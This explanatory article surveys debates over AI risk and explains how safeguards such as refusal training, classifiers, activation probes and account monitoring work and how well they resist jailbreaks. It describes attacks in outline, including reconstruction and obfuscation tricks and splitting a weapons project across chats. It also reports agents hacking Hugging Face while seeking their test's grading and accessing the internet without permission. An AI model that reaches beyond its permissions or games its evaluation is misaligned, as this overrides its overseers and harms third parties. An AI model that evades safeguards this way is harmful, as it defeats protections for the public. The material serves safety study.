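# Middle-ground positions on AI risk: what targeted safeguards and usage limits can and cannot do

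## What is the middle-ground position, and who disagrees with it?

Middle-ground positions on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) lie between the demand that developers stop building more advanced systems and the demand that governments leave AI alone until it has caused demonstrable harm. People in the middle expect companies to keep building and releasing AI. They accept that some harm will follow, and they try to block the most harmful uses with filters, refusals, restricted access, account monitoring, age limits and rules of use. They disagree about which harms are real and where to block harmful uses.

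The dispute escalated in September 2026. On September 8, researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives", according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). That summer, both companies had disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had accessed the internet without permission. In the most prominent case, swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software.

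### The terms of the debate

A safeguard, or guardrail, is any measure that makes an AI system refuse, block, detect or limit a harmful use. Developers can train the model to refuse, or they can add a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful. A usage limit restricts who may use a system, for what, or how much, but not how developers build it. Under tiered access, for example, a developer gives vetted users, such as a hospital laboratory, capabilities that the general public does not get. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

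Much of the knowledge at issue is dual-use, with both protective and harmful applications. An account of how a toxin damages cells helps both doctors and poisoners, and a request's wording may not show which of them is asking. It also matters who holds the model. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are often closed-weight, meaning users can reach them only through the developer's service, where the developer can filter and monitor use. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it responds, and change them.

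The harms also differ. Misuse is when a person deliberately causes harm with an AI system, such as by writing malicious software. Misalignment is when the system pursues something its developers and users did not intend. For example, the agents that hacked Hugging Face were looking for how OpenAI graded their test, which nobody had asked them to do. Structural harm comes from many people's ordinary use, with no single wrongdoer. For example, journalism may shrink if readers get their news from chatbots and stop visiting newspapers' sites.

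Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Nonproliferation means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading, here by restricting models. Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever tool caused it.

### Those who would stop, and those who would wait

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, wants an immediate pause in AI development until scientists have set clear safety rules. He also wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI that outdoes people in every domain, and a treaty with China to avert an arms race. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, joined Sanders at a Washington conference in September 2026 and asked for slower development rather than a pause, a national regulator, and an end to Chinese access to American AI technology.

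People who call for a halt to AI development believe that nobody yet knows how to keep a system smarter than people under human control, so filtering its uses would not solve the problem. Lawmakers have begun to listen. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, used to struggle for their attention. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays an account in which Soares went to Washington in the autumn to meet one representative and about six came through the room with questions. It also relays a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. The poll figure doesn't show how many want a halt, because it also counts people who would settle for a slower pace. In the same roundup, the pollster David Shor ranks AI 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters.

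Investors and officials at the other end of the debate want AI to advance fast and see regulation as the danger. They include David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded a campaign fund with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to support pro-AI candidates. This group argues that restrictions slow innovation and could let China overtake the United States. Trump rejected the September proposal for a slowdown on the same grounds, GZERO Media reported in *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* (2026).

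Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, quoted a technology executive who opposed regulation "until we see some meaningful harm that is actually happening". This wait-and-see rule is reasonable for harms that arrive gradually, because regulators can learn from the early cases. It works badly for a harm that arrives all at once, such as an engineered epidemic. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may write useless rules if they act early but may leave people unprotected if they wait. A company can oppose legal restrictions and still put filters on its own products.

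People's estimates of the chance of disaster are a rather poor guide to which camp they belong to. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, as Harford (2026) recounts in *The problem with P(doom)*. AI forecasters in a project that involves the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Killing a billion people is a less extreme outcome than killing everyone, so the gap between these estimates is wider than the percentages suggest. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and warned of AI's dangers, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Hegemon's *We're all going to die?* (2026) includes a second-hand list that puts Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,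 at 10 to 25%, which is at least as high as Hinton's figure even though Amodei's company trains frontier models.

A better predictor of someone's position is whether they think a model could cause a catastrophe by itself or only as a tool in human hands. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, traces most of today's policy disputes to much the same question, whether AI is a "normal" technology. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), an interviewer asked Ramez Naam, a technologist who favours spreading AI widely, what would change that preference. Naam said it would be a belief that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk".

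### Three versions of the middle

Amodei argues for a middle ground as someone who builds AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he warned against both not building AI, which would deprive people of its benefits or hand the technology to authoritarian powers, and building it too fast, which would be reckless. He wrote that Anthropic had "sought a middle way" by building carefully while still succeeding commercially, so that AI companies would compete on safety. He calls this a race to the top. The approach relies heavily on safeguards because, in his view, they determine whether a criminal can use a model to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

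In the same essay, he moved closer to the people who want to stop. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that a more capable swarm like the one that hacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He therefore asked companies to pace their work, taking enough time to align and safeguard each model and letting outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not get powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. So he disagrees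 with the people who would halt now largely about whether anyone can build such systems safely, and only partly about how much danger to accept.

On how much risk he would accept, Amodei writes that no one can reduce the risks to precisely zero but that the right choices can make them "very small". That is hard to reconcile with the 10 to 25% figure unless one accepts his premise that the danger depends on what builders and governments do. "Very small" is also too vague to audit, and company safety frameworks do not always set a measurable limit either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found one developer's references to "acceptable" risk "vague and discretionary". Sceptics add that developers have an interest in how much risk is judged acceptable. GZERO Media pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were approaching stock market listings, where talk of all-powerful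 models helps, while trouble financing and building data centres gave them a commercial reason to favour a slower pace.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a middle position from the sceptical side. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that AI, like electricity and the internet, will be transformative but slow to spread through the economy, and that it is a tool people can keep under control without drastic measures. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they reduced the thesis to the claim that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, not when developers train it, which gives society many points at which to intervene. On this view, a model's refusals are useful because they deter casual wrongdoers, but the main defences belong where attacks would take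 effect, such as in email filters and the screening of orders for biological materials. With few exceptions, they reject nonproliferation because they expect it to concentrate power and to fail abruptly once a model leaks.

Kapoor and Narayanan were also doubtful about compromise. Some measures, such as transparency, help whichever camp is right, but others reduce one danger while increasing another. Restricting powerful models might contain a superintelligence but worsens the concentration of power, while releasing them openly helps defenders but could let a superintelligence loose. After the hacking in the summer of 2026, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) offered a "constructive middle ground" between safety researchers, who blamed a failure of alignment, and security practitioners, who blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions.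 It proposed making AI companies liable for what their agents do, investing in methods of controlling agents from outside the model, and building defences against specific dangers, starting with cyberattack. Kapoor and Narayanan also admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast abilities could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. These are substantial concessions, since their original argument rested on the claim that harm begins at deployment.

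Narayanan and Kapoor do not state a tolerable probability of extinction, and they think no one should. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), they argue that there is no class of similar past events from which to calculate the probability and no tested model of how extinction would happen, so the state should not limit people's freedom based on such estimates. Their test for a policy is whether it would help, or at least do no harm, if its assumptions turned out wrong. They are stricter than most governments about ordinary catastrophes. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), they cite a 2019 estimate that adequate pandemic preparation would cost most countries one to two dollars per person per year, and complain that governments would not pay it even after COVID. A believer in superintelligence will reply that the test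 assumes what it should prove, because waiting for firmer evidence can do harm if the evidence comes too late.

The third version is *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay in the Breakthrough Journal. Its two writers, who disclaim any expertise in AI, have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental apocalypse. They use the same method here, checking whether each step in a supposed path to catastrophe is plausible. They see little danger from machines with wills of their own and a good deal from governments, criminals and non-state groups with powerful software. They also argue that extinction is the wrong yardstick. A 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ruled out extinction by nuclear war because too few working warheads exist, but such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people.

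The writers tolerate misbehaviour in testing but expect released products to have safeguards against identifiable dangers. They liken the Hugging Face hack to the test flight of a prototype aircraft, which pilots push to extremes to learn where it breaks, and they note that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that it uses in commercial products. The comparison is imperfect because the hack damaged someone else's property outside the test. They also claim that misalignment is an incoherent idea, because critics apply the word both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys its instructions. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the confusion goes away once one specifies whose intentions count. Obeying the request for a bioweapon is a failure to block misuse, whereas hacking a website that nobody mentioned is misalignment.

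### What "accepting some risk" means in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some crime, and without AI 1% of them, or 10 people, succeed. With an AI model's help, 3% succeed, or 30 people. The developer then adds a safeguard that removes 80% of the increase. This prevents 16 of the 20 additional successes, so 14 people succeed, or 1.4%.

The developer can accurately call this safeguard 80% effective, and a critic can also be right that crime is 40% higher than it would be without AI. The filter cannot bring the total below 10 at any setting, because those ten crimes did not depend on the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also separates the harm that would happen without AI from the harm that AI adds, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates each type of attack on the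 assumption that AI gives attackers no significant benefit.

In general, if N people try, a share p₀ succeeds without AI and a share p₁ succeeds with it, then a safeguard that removes a fraction e of the increase prevents N × e × (p₁ − p₀) successes. The number prevented is proportional to p₁ − p₀, which is the marginal risk. If the model had raised the success rate only from 1% to 1.2%, the same safeguard would have prevented 1.6 crimes instead of 16. If attackers could get identical help from another company's model, it would have prevented none.

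The safeguard also blocks some lawful users. If the example includes a million legitimate requests on the same subject and the filter wrongly refuses 1% of them, that is 10,000 refusals for 16 crimes prevented, or 625 per crime. With the smaller increase, it is 6,250 per crime. Whether 625 refusals are justified depends on how harmful the crime is (a stolen password or an epidemic, for example) and on what the refused users were trying to do. A critic of Amodei argued in Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (2026) that once human extinction is included in the calculation, almost any sacrifice to prevent it looks tolerable, however unlikely it is.

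The example also keeps the number of attempts fixed, though a helpful model might lead more people to try. If 2,000 people tried, the safeguard would still hold the success rate to 1.4%, but 28 would succeed, compared with 10 before.

Companies also use different baselines. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that some compare a new model with human performance, some with an earlier state of the world, and some with their own previous model or a competitor's. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect. In the invented numbers, suppose each new model adds four successes after safeguards and its developer measures it against the model before. Every release shows the same small increase, but after three releases the total has risen from 10 to 22. Older industries guard against this with fixed ceilings. American aviation rules allow a failure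 that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Ziosi and colleagues describe frontier developers as mostly relying on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra precautions, as a proxy for risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose better defences, which would work against attempts made with or without AI. If these defences stopped half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the 30 successes would fall to 15 without the developer refusing any requests. Combined with the developer's safeguard, they would cut the total to 7, fewer than before AI. However, someone has to pay for the defences, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that at least 11 high-level panels have recommended better pandemic preparation since 2009 and that governments never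 carried out most of the advice.

People who want to halt AI development object to the calculation itself because it counts people who attempt a crime, while they worry most about an AI system that does the damage with no criminal involved. That case cannot arise without AI, so p₀ is zero and the marginal risk is the whole risk. There is also no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate p₁.

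## How does a safeguard stop a harmful request?

A harmful request to a closed-weight service usually has to get past several safeguards, though a figure like "80% effective" can make them sound like one. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Isabella Duan and colleagues, August 2026), a survey from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, sorts them into five practices. Developers filter the model's training data, then train it to refuse harmful requests. Once it is in service, they monitor its use and control who has access. They also evaluate what the model can do before release, which informs the decision to release it and the design of the other four measures.

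If someone asks a chatbot how to purify a restricted chemical for a weapon, the safeguards in place depend on how the company tested the model. A 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual procedure. Companies test whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to substantially help someone make a chemical weapon. If it does, they add safeguards, test those too, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A test that understates the model's abilities can therefore leave the chatbot with fewer safeguards against the request.

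### What the model learned, and what it learned to refuse

The earliest way to stop a harmful request is to filter the text used to train the model. Developers use keyword filters and classifiers to remove documents about, say, weapons production. But this filtering can't account for who will later ask or why, and drug makers need much of the same chemistry. The Forum's report warns that removing everything an attacker could use would make the model much less useful to scientists and doctors. It adds that a model can combine harmless pieces, such as general chemistry and optimisation methods, into help that no single document contained.

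Users can also supply the missing knowledge themselves. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), a position paper, notes that later training or text in the conversation can restore what a filter removed. For example, someone who pastes a technical paper into the chat only needs the model to explain it. The position paper also ranks filtering as the hardest of the developers' controls for outsiders to tamper with, because they would have to retrain the model from scratch. A developer who filtered badly would have to do the same. Unlearning, which is further training meant to erase particular knowledge from a finished model, costs less, but the Forum reports that a small set of examples may be enough to bring the knowledge back.

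If the model can still answer, the next safeguard is its refusal training. Developers write example conversations in which the assistant declines harmful requests, and train the model to imitate them. They also have people compare pairs of answers, and reward the model for producing the kind people prefer. In a newer variant, another AI system compares the answers using written principles. Refusal adds almost nothing to the running cost because the same model both answers and declines.

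Refusal training changes how the model responds but leaves the underlying ability in place. An attacker who rephrases the request, splits it into steps or hides it in another context may still get an answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a Claude model on jailbreak attempts kept out of the training data. Refusal training alone blocked 14% of them, and adding separate classifiers raised that to over 95%.

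### How Anthropic trains a classifier from written rules

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic started from a list of rules in ordinary language, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The permitted categories, such as listing common medications and explaining school chemistry, keep the classifier from blocking the whole subject.

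They then had a language model without refusal training write questions across all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model removed accidental refusals. To vary the examples, they translated and paraphrased them, wrapped them in known jailbreaks, and prompted a model to invent new attacks, including some that run over several turns. They added harmless text from contractors so the classifier would learn what ordinary requests look like, then trained smaller language models on the labelled collection. When a new danger appears, they can edit the rules and generate fresh examples, which is far easier than filtering the original training data again.

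The input classifier checks the question before the chatbot answers. A template wraps the user's whole input in a description of the task, and the classifier predicts the verdict the way a language model predicts the next word. If the request about the restricted chemical is worded plainly, the classifier should block it. Anthropic also trained this classifier to block prompts that try to set up a code for the chatbot to answer in.

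The output classifier checks the answer while the chatbot is writing it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. This estimate is p(y = 1 | t₁ … tₖ), where y = 1 means "harmful" and t₁ … tₖ are the first k tokens. Training penalises the classifier at each k for the distance between this estimate and the correct label for the full answer, so it learns to recognise a harmful answer from its opening. In use, the system stops the answer when the estimate crosses a set threshold. Sharma and colleagues got better results by using the highest estimate so far instead of the latest one, which fits a system that can't reverse a decision to stop.

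The software around a classifier can also fail. During Anthropic's tests, an implementation error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One participant's apparent jailbreak depended on this bug.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two gaps in this design. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a harmful question through harmless material, for example as fragments in a long piece of computer code, and tells the chatbot to reassemble and answer it. The input classifier does not flag the fragments. In an obfuscation attack, the user has the chatbot disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". An output classifier that cannot see the question cannot decode this. Disguises usually make the chatbot perform worse, but some have less effect than others, so attackers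 can search for the ones that reduce performance least.

Anthropic's 2026 successor replaces the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which scores the question and answer together as the answer appears. In tests, it cut the rate of serious breaches per attempt by about half. It needed 50% more computing than the earlier pair because a larger model checked every answer.

To offset the extra computation, Cunningham and colleagues arranged classifiers in a cascade. A small classifier screens everything and passes the most suspicious tenth or so to a larger one, which makes the decision. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because each one leads to a second check, not a refusal. The cascade, newer models and other engineering improvements together cut the computation by a factor of 5.4. OpenAI also uses two tiers, but its first one identifies the topic, such as biology,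 whereas Anthropic's checks for signs of a jailbreak.

### How a probe reads the model's activations

A probe needs even less computation, because it reuses numbers the language model has already computed instead of processing the text itself. The model computes thousands of these numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small formula that takes them and returns the probability of harm. In the simplest version, p = σ(w·x + b), where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The probe adds little more than one multiplication and one addition per activation. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that, for an open Google model with 27 billion weights, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs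 about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

In the final system built by Cunningham and colleagues, a probe monitors the model's activations in every exchange and sends suspicious exchanges to an external classifier. The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. Because a single odd word can produce a spike in the activations, they averaged the probe's score over 16 consecutive tokens in training. They ran the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. Of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe would have escalated about 5,500, and the full system would have refused about 50. The system used 3.5% of the computing that the older pair of classifiers had needed. That refusal rate applies only to these filters, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

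Google uses probes to detect cyberattacks. These are harder to separate from legitimate work because a request to break into a system can look much like a request to test one. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processed users' prompts. Long prompts were particularly difficult. When the researchers hid attacks in prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, a probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks, because a few harmful lines hardly changed the average. Probes that react to the highest-scoring tokens avoid this problem, but one of them also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The researchers settled on a compromise that averages the score within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

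They compared this probe with a standard alternative, using a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to classify each prompt as an attack or not.

| Type of prompt | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations of several turns | wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
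| Harmless very long prompts | wrongly flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks | missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks using published jailbreaks | missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that an AI rewrote as stories | missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe did this at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues also report an overall error of 2.6% for the probe and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but this average weights false alarms on ordinary traffic far more heavily than missed attacks. That weighting suits a company whose users are nearly all innocent. The last row of the table is a better guide to how the probe handles a determined attacker, which the average barely measures.

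The two methods also work well together. A probe can let through prompts with very low scores, block those with very high ones, and refer the uncertain middle to the language model. Referring 8% of prompts gave a lower overall error than either method alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty. Google has deployed such probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Their probes also check only the prompt, so they can't catch harm that first appears in the answer.

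A safeguard can pass a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the service sends it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. They act in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). That rate is far higher than the 0.05% in the trial on Sonnet 4.5, probably because a session can contain many exchanges and the filters cover more subjects.

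Developers have also considered intervening in secret. One experimental measure the Frontier Model Forum lists against biological misuse is to slow the model down or give useless answers without telling the user. Anthropic planned to silently weaken Fable 5's answers to people who seemed to be building competing frontier models. Researchers protested that they could no longer trust the model's output, and the company switched to rerouting requests openly the day after the launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

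### Checks on conversations and accounts

A check that runs after an answer doesn't have to be as fast as a classifier that can interrupt one. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of this kind that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude writes a short report on whether the request may be harmful and in what way, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review it, with a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and needs to write only a few more words.

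On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1%. On a busy service, even 1% means many false alarms, so the priority score matters to reviewers. Self-assessment also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. But the 78% covers only conversations the stronger classifier flagged, so it leaves out any misuse that both missed. A trick that fools Claude while it answers might also fool it when it assesses the answer. Self-assessment also happens after the user has the answer, so the benefit comes later, when staff investigate or improve the other filters.

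Someone can get past a safeguard that checks one conversation at a time by spreading a project over many. *Quest for 'magic AI kill switch'* (The National, September 2026) reported on a case that Anthropic had disclosed, in which a Houthi weapons cell in Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for a rocket. Anthropic's safeguards blocked some of the requests, but the group got around them by concealing its aims and dividing the work among several chats. The group test-fired a guided rocket, though Anthropic found no evidence that it had fielded a working weapon. It had also built simulation tools that ran offline, where Anthropic could not monitor them.

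Account monitoring is meant to catch harmful requests that are spread over many questions. The developer checks a user's behaviour over weeks or months for patterns such as repeated questions about the same dangerous process or repeated attempts to get around the filters. In the restricted chemical example, one question about solvents is no cause for suspicion, but thirty questions that together cover the steps of a synthesis might be. The Forum notes that an attacker can divide the questions among several accounts, and that a scientist's legitimate research can look much the same as a weapons project. Closer surveillance would help with both problems but would reduce everyone's privacy.

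When monitoring finds an attacker, the developer can close the accounts and warn others. In 2025, a group that Anthropic suspected of working for the Chinese state used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the organisations and worked with the authorities, according to Westword's *White House Wants to Vet Powerful AI Models for Risks*. By then the attackers had succeeded in a small number of cases. A ban ends a campaign but doesn't undo what it has already achieved, so its value depends on how early the developer notices.

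### Who may use the model

Access rules apply before anyone types a request. Developers can check a customer's identity, block countries under sanctions, or release a model first to a small, closely monitored group and widen access later. The Forum notes that people can get around these rules with stolen identities or software that disguises their location. Identity checks also exclude people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

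Tiered access lets a developer set the filters differently for different customers. Claude Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5, but Anthropic lifted some of its safeguards and offered it only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure operators. Help Net Security reported that the programme for such partners included about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries. Partners can therefore get help finding software flaws, while the public version would send those requests to a weaker model. For these requests, the developer relies on its judgement of the partner and on the partner's own security instead of the filter.

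Access control is the main safeguard for some models. Biological foundation models, which learn from biological data such as genetic sequences, have no representation of what a user intends and cannot refuse requests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls access control the most consequential layer of safeguards for these models because it determines whether the developer can enforce any of the later layers. Access control matters for chatbots too, since monitoring and account bans work only on a closed-weight service.

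### How much protection the layers add up to

Security engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. Sharma and colleagues compare it to slices of Swiss cheese, where something gets through only if the holes line up. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that if one layer fails, others should prevent the harm, limit it or alert staff. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who helped write a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism, said in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that a developer who uses the full set of tools can make a closed-weight model "not perfectly secure, but very secure". He expects a major attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed-weight model whose developer did not use them all.

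The security of layered safeguards depends on whether the layers fail on the same requests. Suppose three layers each let through 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, then of 1,000 harmful requests, 100 pass the first layer, 10 pass the second and 1 passes the third, a combined rate of 0.1%. But a disguise that gets a request past one filter may well get it past the next. If each later layer lets through half of the requests that passed the one before, 50 pass the second layer and 25 pass the third, a combined rate of 2.5%.

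In both cases, each layer may still let through 10% of requests when tested alone. The cases differ only in the conditional rates, the share of requests passing one layer that also pass the next. In general, the combined rate is P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2), where P(2 | 1) is the chance of passing the second layer after passing the first. Developers therefore need to test the layers together as well as separately.

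Layers that use different information should have fewer failures in common. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence of this when they compared how detectors ranked a set of jailbreak attempts. The larger of two external classifiers ranked the attempts more like the smaller classifier than like a probe based on the model's activations. Combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and it used less compute. The probe and the classifiers were trained on the same kind of examples, though, so an attack unlike those examples could still get past all of them.

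The number of answers an attacker needs also matters. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice making a chemical weapon would need reliable, detailed answers to most of the questions involved, and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one. If the attacker had an independent 2.5% chance of getting each of eight answers, the chance of getting all eight on the first try would be practically zero. A universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field, removes that protection because an attacker who finds one can use it on all eight questions. Anthropic therefore pays outside testers to look specifically for universal jailbreaks.

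Attackers can also keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. At 2.5% per attempt, the chance would be 92%. Closing the account after ten attempts would reduce those chances to about 1% and 22%. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their later attempts are likely to do better than this calculation assumes. They can also open new accounts, so the limit holds only if the developer can recognise the same person coming back.

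## How well do safeguards hold up under attack?

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. Since every safeguard can fail, the useful measurement is how much work it takes to break one. AISI measures how long its testers need to find a universal jailbreak. That time rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025).

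In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. Getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Differences in models' general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in their resistance (R² = 0.097), and Davies credits the gains to engineering effort. If he is right, companies can't count on their safeguards improving just because their models do, but they can strengthen those safeguards with more engineering work.

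These times are for experts, and a novice would probably need much longer. But an expert who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with others. Automation also makes hours of labour a less useful measure. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### What it costs to break each company's model

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, launched a leaderboard in July 2026 that measures in dollars how much work it takes to break a model's safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same 1,500 jailbreaks against four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. A program assembled 1,000 at random from known techniques, and one experienced tester assembled the other 500.

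The tests used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for technical content that is dangerous regardless of the asker's purpose, and half stated a harmful aim. A jailbreak counted as universal if it drew detailed, usable answers to at least 54 (75%) of a domain's requests. To save money, the testers first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per domain and dropped it for that domain if it failed on more than half.

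Without a jailbreak, the models refused nearly everything, even when the testers asked each question ten times. Grok answered 15 of the 180 technical requests at least once, Gemini and GPT answered one each, and Claude answered none. The models differed much more when the testers used jailbreaks. Of the 1,000 random jailbreaks, 63 were universal in at least one domain on Grok and 18 on Gemini. Of the expert's 500, 385 (77%) worked on Grok and 231 (46%) on Gemini. None of the 1,500 was universal on Claude or GPT.

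Timm and colleagues turned these counts into costs in two ways. The simpler way divides what the testers spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which gives $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a figure of $24 for Grok's cyber domain alone. But a real attacker needs only one jailbreak, has to check that it works reliably, and may find ten variations on a single trick instead of ten different ones. The second measure allows for all this. It is approximately

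cost = price per attempt × jailbreaks tried before one works × attempts spent on each.

As a made-up example, suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, one jailbreak in 50 works, and the attacker tries each one ten times. Finding a working jailbreak then costs $0.05 × 50 × 10 = $25. Near-duplicates raise this cost because they make working jailbreaks harder to find. The table gives the results of the second measure, in US dollars.

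| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 102 | over 14,200 | 136 | 164 | 206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 307 | over 14,200 | 393 | 316 | 581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over 14,200 | over 14,200 | over 14,200 | over 14,200 | over 14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over 14,200 | over 14,200 | over 14,200 | over 14,200 | over 14,200 |

The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower limit for searches that found nothing. If none of 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of that kind would. The limit is the same for Grok's biology safeguards and for everything on Claude because it reflects how far the testers searched, not how strong each safeguard is. It applies only to this kind of search, so an attacker with a better method might pay less.

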